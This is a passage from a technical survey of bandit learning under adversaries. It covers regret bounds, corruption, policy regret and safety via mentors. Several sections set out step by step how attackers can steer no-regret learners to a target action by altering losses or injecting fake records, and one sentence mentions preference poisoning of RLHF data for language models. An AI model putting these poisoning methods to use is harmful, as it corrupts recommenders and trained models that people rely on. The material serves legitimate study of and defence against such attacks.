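| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 10,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 91,200 | 2,200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
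| 1,000 | over 100,000 | 11,200 | 2,400 | 4,400 |
| 10,000 | over 100,000 | over 100,000 | 3,200 | 23,200 |

Always showing one of the worse headlines would give a pseudo-regret of 100,000 on the original losses, so bounds above that are useless. In the last row, the table uses Tsallis-INF's worst-case rate, $\sqrt{KT}$, because it is lower than the algorithm's corruption rate.

The last two columns define regret differently. Zimmert and Seldin measure it on the altered losses, whereas Gupta and colleagues measure it on the original ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that the original losses are the ones that matter in a case like click fraud, because the site wants to please real visitors, not bots. Switching from one measure to the other changes the regret by at most 2C.

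If regret is measured on the original losses, no algorithm can avoid regret of order C. Suppose one headline always has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess in those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average. Exp3's √T guarantee doesn't contradict this, since it applies to the altered losses.

The constants are again large. With ten headlines, a million rounds and a failure probability of 1%, BARBAR picks headlines uniformly at random throughout its first epoch, which lasts about 123,000 rounds. Tsallis-INF's explicit bound is more useful. For the two headlines with a gap of 0.1, it rises from about 750 without corruption to 950 for C = 100 and 2,400 for C = 1,000, with regret measured on the altered losses.

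If bots make up a fixed share of visitors, C grows in proportion to T and none of these bounds stays logarithmic. Exp3++, an earlier algorithm by Seldin and Slivkins, still has polylogarithmic regret in this setting if the corruption never reduces a gap by more than about half. Zimmert and Seldin could not prove the same for Tsallis-INF.

### Lower regret when a good action exists

The worst-case rate √(KT) is larger than necessary if some action has a low total loss $L^*$. In October 2026, Zhang gave an algorithm whose pseudo-regret is of order $\sqrt{KL^*}+K$ against an adversary and $\sum_a(\ln T)/\Delta(a)$ on random losses with a single best action. It does not need $L^*$ or T as input. With ten actions and a million rounds, an action that loses in 1% of rounds has $L^*$ = 10,000, which lowers the worst-case rate from about 3,200 to about 320.

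Earlier algorithms had an extra logarithmic factor either in this bound or in the worst case. The obstacle for Tsallis-INF is an action that the learner takes with a tiny probability $p$. If this action has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0, it adds about $\sqrt p$ to the variance term in the proof but only $p$ to the learner's expected loss. The ratio of $\sqrt p$ to $p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so a bound in terms of loss can't account for the variance term.

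Before drawing an action, Zhang's algorithm therefore lowers small probabilities, sets the smallest to zero for that round and scales up the rest. When the learner's total loss has reached 10,000, the algorithm skips actions whose probability would have been below roughly 0.15%. It also uses implicit exploration, as Exp3-IX does, and its learning rate depends on the loss so far instead of the number of rounds.

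### Protecting a known baseline

A site that adopts a learning algorithm often already has a workable rule, such as an editor's rotation of headlines. Ordinary regret bounds allow the algorithm to fall behind this rule by order √T while exploring, even if the rule is nearly optimal.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) addresses this in the full-information setting with an algorithm called COMPASS-Hedge. The algorithm falls behind the baseline by at most order ln² T and keeps the other two guarantees up to logarithmic factors. It can handle an adaptive adversary only if the adversary's total reaction to the learner's past behaviour is at most order √T.

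Later in the year, the same researchers extended the result to partial feedback in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026). Their second algorithm, DUET, works when the learner picks several items at once, such as the links on a route, and sees the loss of each. Its expected loss exceeds the baseline's by only order log T. Its regret relative to any fixed choice is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when an adversary sets the losses, and polylogarithmic in T when the losses are random and there is a single best choice.

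DUET mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm, starting with equal shares, and adjusts the mixture by two tests:

- If the learning algorithm's estimated regret exceeds a set budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts with a smaller share for the learning algorithm.
- Otherwise, if the baseline has fallen behind the best fixed choice by more than four times the budget, DUET doubles the learning algorithm's share.

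Whenever the share goes up, the learning algorithm has already built an estimated lead over the baseline. This lead offsets most of what the algorithm might later lose with the larger share. Each restart adds at most a fixed loss beyond what the lead offsets, and there are only about log T restarts.

The baseline must use every item with positive probability, though it need not use every combination of items. If it never used a link, DUET could learn about that link only by departing from the baseline, and a strict limit on departures could then force regret of order T/log T against the best route. The extra logarithmic factors in the adversarial guarantee are also partly unavoidable. Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues showed in 2008 that a learner with regret of exactly order √T to the best of two experts can be made to fall behind the experts' average by order √T.

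### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d features, and its mean loss is a weighted sum of those features, with the same unknown weights for every action. Taking one action therefore provides information about others. A poor action can be worth taking a few times if its loss helps the learner distinguish between two good ones.

For a finite set of actions, the lowest achievable pseudo-regret on random losses grows like $c^*\ln T$, where $c^*$ reflects the least regret needed to collect enough information. The constant $c^*$ can be far below 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. An algorithm from 2021 nearly achieved the $c^*\ln T$ rate and also had a √T adversarial guarantee, but it relied on testing for departures from randomness, as SAO does. Algorithms in the style of Tsallis-INF had bounds that depended on 1/Δ instead of $c^*$.

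*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, November 2026) closed this gap. Its algorithm uses no tests and has regret of order $c^*\ln K\ln T$ on random losses and $\sqrt{dT\ln K}$ against an adversary.

Corruption can still cause high regret even when a small gap would be easy to detect in clean data. In some problems, $c^*$ stays bounded while Δ becomes arbitrarily small, yet corruption C can provably force regret of order $\sqrt{C/\Delta}$, up to a limit of √T. This happens because an adversary needs to change the losses only slightly to hide a small gap.

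### Finding the best action instead of avoiding losses

In best-arm identification, only the final choice matters. For example, a site might test headlines on 100,000 visitors and then print the winner, without caring about clicks during the test. Performance is measured by the probability of naming the wrong action after T rounds. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. Its result dates from 2018, and the current version adds proofs checked by the Lean proof assistant.

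Picking actions uniformly at random throughout is essentially optimal against an oblivious adversary. When the losses are random, a learner can do much better by dropping bad actions early and concentrating on the close contenders. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that, in general, no learner can achieve the best error rates in both cases.

The loss of speed can be large. Order the actions from best to worst, write $\Delta_k$ for the gap of the k-th, and let $\Delta_1$ equal $\Delta_2$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed on random losses is

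- $\max_k k/\Delta_k^2$ for a learner that knows the losses are random,
- $(1/\Delta_1)\max_k k/\Delta_k$ for one that must also withstand an adversary,
- $K/\Delta_1^2$ for uniform sampling.

Suppose there are 200 headlines, the second-best has a gap of 0.01, and the gaps grow in proportion to the square root of the rank, up to 0.1 for the worst. The three expressions are then 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million. If all the gaps are equal, the expressions are equal too, and uniform sampling is good enough in both cases.

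A robust learner is slower because it can't rely on plain averages, which an adversary can bias. It has to use importance-weighted estimates, which are noisy for actions it takes with low probability. Until the learner has identified the good actions, it can't take them often enough to reduce the noise. If it commits sooner based on early results, an adversary can mislead it by giving an action high losses early and low losses later.

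The same paper gives a simple algorithm, P1, that nearly matches the lower bound for robust learners in the cases where the paper compares them. In each round, P1 ranks the actions by estimated performance and picks the k-th with probability proportional to 1/k. With 200 headlines, the top-ranked headline gets about 17% of the rounds and the lowest-ranked about 0.09%, compared with 0.5% each under uniform sampling. Every action therefore gets at least about a sixth of the rounds it would get under uniform sampling, so P1's guarantee against an adversary is weaker by only a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

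## What if the adversary reacts to the learner or wants to steer it?

If the environment reacts to the learner, the losses used to compute regret depend partly on the learner's past actions. Regret can then be low even though the learner has made its situation much worse.

Suppose a shop chooses a high or low price each day, and a rival copies the price the shop charged the day before. The shop's loss depends on both prices.

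| Shop's price | Loss if the rival's price is high | Loss if the rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If a shop always charges the low price, its rival does too from the second day on, and the shop loses 0.6 a day. Its regret is zero, because the high price would have lost 0.9 a day against the same rival prices. If the shop always charges the high price, the rival does too, and the shop loses only 0.3 a day. But its regret is 0.2 a day, because the low price would have lost only 0.1 a day against the rival's high prices.

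A no-regret algorithm therefore ends up charging the low price, because each day at the high price adds at least 0.2 to the regret, whatever the rival charges that day. Exp3's bound on pseudo-regret holds here, since its proof requires only that the losses don't depend on the current draw. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 167, so Exp3 charges the high price on at most about 830 days on average. Its expected total loss is at least about 5,750, compared with 3,000 for always charging the high price.

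### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that allows for such reactions. Let $\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the loss in round t, which may now depend on all the actions so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner with the total of $\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$, as if the adversary reacted to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly took action $a$. Policy regret replaces the past actions as well:

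$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big]\;-\;\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a,\dots,a).$$

The second term is the loss the learner would have incurred if it had taken $a$ in every round. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret and ordinary pseudo-regret are the same.

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can even lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose a website finds a headline so annoying that readers ignore whatever it shows next. If the site keeps showing that headline, it loses 1 in every later round. Any other headline would also lose 1 in those rounds, so the site's regret stops growing.

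No algorithm can keep policy regret small against every adaptive adversary. An adversary can work out which action the learner is most likely to take in round 1. If the learner takes it, the adversary gives every action a loss of 1 in all later rounds, and otherwise it gives every action a loss of 0. With K actions, the learner takes that action with probability at least 1/K, so its expected loss is at least (T − 1)/K. Playing any other action in every round would have incurred no loss. With two headlines and 10,000 rounds, the expected policy regret is at least about 5,000, but the ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round. The learner has no way to know beforehand that its first action will raise later losses, and its later choices cannot lower them.

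Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary designed against Exp3. It repeats Exp3's calculations on the actions it sees and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 would give it. Exp3 then divides the observed loss by that same probability, so its estimate is always 1. Each headline therefore becomes a little less likely whenever the site shows it, the two probabilities stay close to 1/2, and the site's total loss is about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. If the site had always shown politics, the probability the adversary calculates for politics, and therefore the loss, would have fallen towards zero, and the total would have been only about 83 with the usual learning rate.

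*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an algorithm with low policy regret must also have low ordinary regret. The pricing example shows that it need not, since always charging the high price has zero policy regret but an ordinary regret of 0.2 a day. A designer sometimes has to choose which of the two to keep low.

### An adversary that forgets

The trap works because the adversary remembers the first action forever. If losses depend only on the current action and the previous m actions, a learner can recover from its mistakes. The rival shop has m = 1, and an oblivious adversary has m = 0.

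Arora and colleagues' remedy, called mini-batching, turns an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm pick an action, and take that action throughout the block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss of the block, as if it were the loss of a single round.

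After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary has forgotten everything before the block. From then on, the losses are the same as if the learner had taken this action from the start. Only the first m rounds of each block can mislead the comparison, and they add at most m per block. If the original algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau.$$

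Longer blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. For an algorithm with regret of order √J, the two effects balance when τ is of order $T^{1/3}$, and the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$.

The bounds are much weaker than those for ordinary regret. For Exp3 with ten actions and a million rounds, Arora and colleagues choose blocks of about 18 rounds, a length that doesn't depend on m. The bound is then about 109,000 for m = 1, or 0.11 per round, and about 327,000 for m = 5. If m is known to be 5, blocks of about 85 rounds reduce the second bound to about 176,000.

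The same idea applies when the learner and its opponent play a multi-step game in each episode. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent's behaviour depends on the learner's last m policies, so it settles once the learner has used the same policy for m episodes. Policy regret compares the learner's performance with that of the best fixed policy, played against the opponent's settled response to that policy.

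Hu and colleagues limit the total size of the adversary's reactions, as the previous section described, but let it remember everything. Their condition can still exclude an adversary with a memory of one round if its reactions are large, as when the learner incurs a fixed penalty for every change of action.

### When changing actions is costly

Such penalties are common. A factory may have to reconfigure a production line, and a website that keeps rearranging its front page annoys its readers. Suppose an oblivious adversary sets the losses and the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action. With mini-batching, the learner changes its action at most once per block, and its regret, including the penalties, is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

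Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With full information, regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ is still possible. The missing feedback therefore changes the power of T in the minimax regret, whereas without switching costs it only adds a factor that depends on K. Dekel and colleagues describe bandits with switching costs as the first known problem where missing feedback changes the power of T.

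The idea behind the proof appeared earlier the same year, in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013). The loss of politics follows a random walk, and the loss of sport follows the same walk shifted up or down by a small amount ε. A site that keeps showing one headline sees only a random walk, which looks the same whether that headline is better or worse. The site gets evidence about which is better only when it switches, because the loss then changes by one step of the walk plus or minus ε.

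An ordinary random walk soon drifts out of the range from 0 to 1, so Dekel and colleagues built a walk that drifts less. The baseline in round t is the baseline of an earlier round plus fresh noise. Changing the last 1 in t's binary form to a 0 gives the number of that earlier round. Round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000), which builds on round 160, then 128, then the starting value, so its baseline contains only four pieces of noise. Over a million rounds, no baseline contains more than 20, so the losses almost always stay in range. Each switch still reveals little, because it lets the learner compare at most 20 pairs of rounds.

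The rate follows from a calculation that ignores logarithms and the number of actions. Each switch provides evidence of order ε² about which action is better, so the learner needs about 1/ε² switches to identify it. The learner either makes those switches and incurs about 1/ε² in penalties, or loses about εT by taking the worse action too often. When ε is $T^{-1/3}$, both amounts are $T^{2/3}$.

The explicit lower bound is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2T)$, which is only about 11 for ten actions and a million rounds.

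Since a switching penalty is a special case of an adversary with a memory of one round, $T^{2/3}$ is also the best possible rate for policy regret against adversaries with short memories. Another consequence is that any bandit algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T, including Exp3, must switch actions often on some loss sequence. The share of rounds in which it switches shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log T.

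### Exploiting a predictable learner

An opponent can exploit a learner without reacting to it. *Mean-Based Algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) studies learners that give a low probability to any action whose average reward so far is clearly below the best. These include some versions of Exp3 and Hedge. Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that an auctioneer can exploit a bidder that learns this way by starting with low prices and raising them later.

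For example, suppose that an item is worth 0.5 to the bidder in every round. The price is 0.2 for the first 5,000 rounds and 0.8 for the next 5,000. By the halfway point the bidder has gained 1,500. It then loses 0.3 on each purchase, but buying still has a higher total gain than not buying until the very end, so the bidder keeps buying for most of the second half. If it buys in every round, its total gain is zero.

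The regret is also zero, because "always buy" and "never buy" both end with a gain of zero. A bidder that stopped when the price rose would have kept the 1,500, but regret here compares the learner only with fixed actions. Durmann and Kleber note that in some other repeated games, unlike in auctions, both sides can benefit when one of them learns this way.

### Attackers with a favourite action

Some attackers only want the learner to take a particular action and don't care how much regret it incurs. A seller may want its own product recommended, and a drug company may want most patients in a trial to receive its treatment.

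In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the attacker sees the learner's action and the resulting loss in each round, and can change the loss before the learner sees it. The attack succeeds if the learner takes the attacker's target action in all but a vanishing share of rounds while the total size of these changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

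The attack is easy if the attacker knows the mean losses. Suppose again that politics has a mean loss of 0.4 and sport 0.5, and that the attacker wants the site to show sport. Whenever a visitor clicks on politics, the attacker erases the click with probability 1/3, which raises the mean observed loss of politics to 0.6. The mean observed loss of sport is now lower by 0.1, so by the same estimate as before, UCB1 shows politics about 720 times in 10,000 rounds and sport in the other 9,280. The attacker erases only about 144 clicks.

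The attacker needs to change few losses because it acts only when the learner chooses something other than sport, which soon becomes rare. Making sport look better instead would take many more changes, since the attacker would have to alter sport's losses in almost every round.

Jun and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the actions' mean losses. Each time the learner takes a non-target action, the attacker changes the loss just enough to keep that action's average worse than the target's by a safety margin. A total change of order log T is enough against both UCB and ε-greedy, which explores at random with a shrinking probability.

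In their simulations with two actions, ε-greedy chose the worse action, which the attacker was targeting, in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in only 6 without the attack. UCB chose it in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack and in only 156 without the attack. These attacks could change a reward by any amount, and much of the change came in one large early step. An attacker can't make such a large change on a website where the only possible responses are a click and no click.

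### How a regret guarantee helps the attacker

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, proved that an attacker can steer every no-regret bandit algorithm, including those such as Exp3 that, unlike UCB, have guarantees against adversarial losses. The attacker needs to know only how fast the algorithm's regret grows, and all the altered losses stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that the target's loss is never above 1 − ρ, for some fixed ρ > 0. The attack and its proof are then short:

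1. **Change the other actions only.** Whenever the learner takes a non-target action, the attacker reports a loss of 1. It leaves the target's losses alone.
2. **The guarantee applies to the altered losses.** The learner sees one loss per round, so it can't distinguish the attack from an environment in which every non-target action always has a loss of 1. Its regret in that environment is at most some R that grows more slowly than T.
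3. **The target is now the best action in hindsight.** Each time the learner takes another action, its regret grows by at least ρ. On average, it can therefore do this at most R/ρ times.
4. **The cost is at most R/ρ.** The attacker changes losses only in those rounds, by at most 1 each time.

The learner's own regret guarantee leads it to play the adversary's target action. An algorithm with lower regret is easier to steer because it stops playing the other actions sooner.

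If the target's loss can be as high as 1, raising the other losses to 1 isn't enough to make the target better, so the attacker also has to lower the target's losses. For a learner with regret of order √T, the attacker caps the target's loss in round t at $1-t^{-1/4}$. The gap between the target and the other actions is then at least 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.03 after a million. The reductions, made in almost every round, add up to order $T^{3/4}$. The learner takes other actions at most about $\sqrt T/T^{-1/4}=T^{3/4}$ times, so the total change to the losses it incurs is also of order $T^{3/4}$. For regret of order $T^\alpha$, the total change is of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$.

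Ma and Zhou also proved that an attack designed to work without knowing the algorithm must change the losses by a total of at least order $T^\alpha$ against some learner with regret of that order. Their example is a version of Exp3 with a very low learning rate. It gives up an action only after the action has built up a loss of order $T^\alpha$, so if the action has no loss of its own, the attacker has to add all of it. The lower bound matches the total change made by the first attack but is below that of the second, so against learners with √T regret, the minimum change needed in the second case is between √T and $T^{3/4}$.

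Ma and Zhou attacked Exp3 and ExpRb, a version of Exp3 built to withstand a fixed amount of corruption, called its budget. Their experiments used two actions and a million rounds. The better action always had a loss of 0, and the target had a loss of 0.5 in one experiment and 1 in the other. The percentages are the shares of rounds in which the learner chose the target.

| Learner | Target's loss 0.5 | Attack cost | Target's loss 1 | Attack cost |
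|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, no attack | 1.5% | 0 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, budget $T^{0.5}$ | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, budget $T^{0.7}$ | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, budget $T^{0.9}$ | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

ExpRb resists better when it assumes a larger budget, but it no longer has √T regret with the two larger budgets. With the largest, it chooses the target about half the time.

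### Regret on which losses?

Exp3's regret guarantee and Ma and Zhou's theorem both hold because the guarantee applies to the losses the learner sees. On the altered losses, Exp3 does almost as well as the best action, which is now the target. On the original losses in the first experiment, the target's loss is 0.5 higher per round than the other action's, so Exp3's regret is about 490,000.

Some of the corruption-robust algorithms in the previous section have guarantees on the original losses, but those guarantees assume a weaker adversary that must alter the losses before the learner chooses. Jun and colleagues point out that the attack is also measured differently, since corruption C includes changes that the learner never sees. To have the same effect on the website without seeing its choices, the attacker would have to erase a third of the potential clicks on politics in all 10,000 rounds.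 C would then be about 2,000, although the site would see only 144 of the changes. The attack raises the site's pseudo-regret on the original losses to about 930, so even a guarantee that this regret never exceeds C wouldn't rule out the attack.

Low regret on the original losses prevents steering if the target action is worse by a fixed gap, since taking it in most rounds would cause regret proportional to $T$. It doesn't prevent steering if the gap can shrink as $T$ grows. Ma and Zhou give an example in which one action always has a loss of $1-1/\sqrt T$ and the other a loss of 1. A learner that takes the worse action in every round has regret of only $\sqrt T$. If two products have equal click rates, a recommender can always favour one without any regret, which is bad for the other seller.

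### Detecting altered losses

A learner that expects random losses can check whether they behave like random draws. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024) propose such a test in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*. After each new observation of an action, the learner computes the action's average so far and a margin of error, which together give a range for the true mean. If any two of an action's ranges don't overlap, the learner concludes that someone has altered the data. The designer can limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole game to a chosen δ.

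The test is effective against attacks like those of Jun and colleagues, which force an action's average down abruptly. For UCB1 and ε-greedy, whether an attack can go undetected depends partly on luck. If the first reward the learner records for another action is far enough above the target action's mean, an attacker can't push that other action's average below the target's without being detected.

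This protection doesn't extend to most click data. If the learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with two actions and δ = 5%, the first reward would have to exceed the target's mean by about 1.56, which is impossible. In the website attack, if the attacker erases a third of the clicks on politics from the first visitor on, the responses the learner sees are independent draws with a mean loss of 0.6. An unpopular headline would produce the same data, so no test based on the losses alone can detect the attack.

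In the adversarial setting, losses can change abruptly for legitimate reasons, so an abrupt change doesn't prove that there was an attack. Ma and Zhou say that defending against an attacker who promotes a target is an open problem.

### Attackers who can only add fake records

Real attackers can rarely change genuine users' responses, but they can open fake accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add false records, each with a valid rating or click. Unlike an attacker who alters genuine responses, this one can rate any item, including one that the learner hasn't just recommended.

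Suppose the site has shown politics 1,000 times with an average loss of 0.4. If the attacker adds 500 records of visitors who ignored politics, the average rises to (400 + 500)/1,500 = 0.6. The fake records also shrink UCB's margin of error. Zeng and colleagues prove that once an action's average is sufficiently worse than the target's, UCB won't take that action again for a time that grows exponentially with the number of records. One batch of order log T records per action can therefore be enough for the whole game. If a large batch would attract attention, the attacker can add smaller ones at intervals.

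Wang and colleagues' test would catch the batch in this example. With δ = 5%, the range for politics is about 0.30 to 0.50 before the attack and 0.52 to 0.68 after it, so the two ranges don't overlap. An attacker who started earlier and kept the average near 0.6 throughout could avoid detection.

An attacker may instead be able to act only before deployment. Many systems start from a log of past interactions, and *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who adds fake records to that log and then has no further access. The attacker needs on the order of K log T fake records to make UCB choose the target in every later round, provided the target's mean reward is clearly above the lowest possible reward.

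If the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward, fake bad ratings can't pull the other actions below it. The attacker must also add fake good ratings for the target, which genuine feedback gradually dilutes. The required number of fake ratings rises to order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, and about two-thirds of them promote the target. With ten actions and a million rounds, this is about 52,000, ignoring constants, compared with about 140 when bad ratings are enough.

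Real attackers also often use promotion. Zeng, Poon and colleagues cite a study of Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. Most earlier attacks in the literature instead made competitors look worse.

### Hidden hostile participants

An attacker can also target a bandit learner without changing the losses, by altering the context the learner sees or replacing the action it has chosen. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists both kinds of attack, though it deals mainly with attacks on the human preference data used to train language models.

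*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which some members secretly replace their part of the planned action. The learner plans for the whole team and sees the outcome, but it doesn't know which members are hostile or what they actually did.

Sun and Wang measure security regret, which compares the highest return that any policy can guarantee against the hostile members with the lowest return that those members could have forced on each policy the team used. Security regret is the sum of return regret and the response gap. Return regret is the highest guaranteed return minus the return the team actually achieved, and the response gap is the achieved return minus the lowest the hostile members could have forced.

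The learner may learn nothing about the response gap from past feedback. Suppose a team of two delivers a parcel every day by one of two routes, and the second member is hostile. This member could destroy the parcel on one route but can do no harm on the other. So far it has behaved well on both, so every parcel has arrived and the return regret is zero. The learner would see the same results if the dangerous route were the other one. In at least one of these cases, the learner therefore plans the dangerous route at least half the time on average, and its security regret over 10,000 days is at least 5,000. Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem.

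If the hostile members cause as much harm as they can in every episode, the response gap is zero and the learner can adapt. Hostile members that wait before attacking are harder to guard against than ones that attack immediately. Sun and Wang give an algorithm whose expected security regret is at most the expected response gap plus a term that grows as the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not need to identify the hostile members, but it relies on an optimization step for which no efficient method is known. The constants in the bound are also so large that, for a task with five steps per episode, ten states and four joint actions, the bound is below the largest possible regret only after about 20 billion episodes, even if the response gap is zero.

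## Does low regret make a learning system safe?

A regret bound limits the total of a learner's excess losses, but not the size of each one. Suppose a system sets drug doses for T = 1,000,000 patients and has a regret of √T = 1,000. It may have done worse than the best policy by 0.001 for every patient. Or it may have matched that policy for 999,000 patients and done worse by 1, the largest possible amount, for the other 1,000. If a loss of 1 stands for a death, the second case includes 1,000 deaths that the best policy would have avoided.

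Giving fatal errors a much larger loss doesn't help. The bounds require losses between 0 and 1, so a designer who considers a death a million times as bad as a headache has to give a death a loss of 1 and a headache a loss of 0.000001. A regret of 1,000 still allows 1,000 deaths, and it now allows a billion headaches. Algorithms that protect a known baseline, such as DUET, have a smaller allowance, but it still grows like log T, and the learner may use it up in a few disastrous rounds.

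### Exploration assumes that mistakes can be undone

UCB1 takes every action once before it compares them, and Exp3 gives every action some chance of being chosen in every round. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that most online learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works. That is reasonable for choosing headlines, but a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

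Standard models exclude irreparable mistakes by assumption. In online learning, each loss is at most 1, and ordinary regret does not count any damage the learner does to its own future. The adversary in the previous section that punished the first action for ever is an example. In reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the environment, researchers usually assume that the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, or that the learner can get from any state to any other.

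Without such assumptions, trial and error can fail at the first step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to permanently low losses, the other leads to permanently high losses, and the learner can only guess which is which.

A learner might stay safe by doing nothing when it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can either abstain, with a loss of 0, or commit to an existing policy. Committing gains at most 1, but its loss has no upper limit. The policy works well in familiar contexts, and its loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts.

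If contexts are on average 10,000 units away from the familiar one and L is 1, a learner that always commits in the first round may lose 9,999 on average in that round alone. If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret. Even a cautious learner can have high regret. Suppose a game has 1,000 rounds, every context is 1,000 units away, and committing either gains 1 every time or loses 999 every time. A learner that never commits may miss a gain of 1,000, while one that commits even once may lose 999. If a fair coin decides which case holds, the expected regret is at least 499.5 whatever the learner does.

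Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only in a region around the familiar context, and only where the data don't already show that committing is harmful. Its regret grows more slowly than T when contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but the regret bound depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor can tell the learner what it can't safely find out by itself. In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, a round runs like this:

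1. An adversary picks a context $x_t$, described by $n$ numbers.
2. The learner takes an action or asks the mentor for help.
3. If it asks, the mentor reveals the action $\pi^m(x_t)$ that the mentor's own policy would take, and the learner takes it.
4. The learner avoids a catastrophe in this round with probability $s_t(x_t,a_t)$, given that none has happened before.

The payoff of a round is this probability, so the natural objective is the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the whole game. This product can be close to zero even when the average payoff is close to 1. If every round has a risk of 0.001, the average payoff is 0.999, but the chance of surviving a million rounds is less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. A 99% chance of surviving that many rounds requires a risk of about 10⁻⁸ per round.

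Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}s_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}s_t(x_t,a_t).$$

Plaut and colleagues require this total, and not just its average per round, to approach 0 as the horizon grows. The learner knows the horizon and is more careful in a longer game. They also require the share of rounds in which it asks for help to approach 0, so that it becomes self-sufficient. The mentor need not be perfect, but the learner is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor. They suggest that it may be better not to use such a system where no mentor is almost always safe.

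The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality we see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. To learn from the mentor's answers, it needs some link between contexts. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action in one context is almost as good in a similar one. For every pair of contexts $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|s_t(x,\pi^m(x))-s_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

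For example, if a doctor recommends a biopsy for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same advice should be nearly as good for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

### What happens with too few queries

Even with this assumption, the learner may need constant supervision. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In the worst case, then, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the contexts are independent, uniform draws between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance. The proof builds a hard problem with two actions:

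1. **Divide the range of contexts into f equal sections.** In each section, a coin toss decides which action is safe.
2. **Make the other action slightly dangerous.** Its risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, the most that local generalization allows.
3. **Keep the sections independent.** Both actions are harmless at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next. The mentor's answer in one section provides no information about the others.
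4. **Use many more sections than there are queries, but far fewer than there are rounds.** The learner has to guess in most sections, and the small risks add up.

Suppose L = 1, and the learner makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds while the adversary uses 10,000 sections. The learner can find the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, it guesses wrong half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1/40,000. These risks add up to about 11.25, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

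The adversary can't use too many sections, because the risks shrink as the sections narrow. With a million sections, even a learner that was wrong in every round would avoid catastrophe at least 60% of the time.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar contexts

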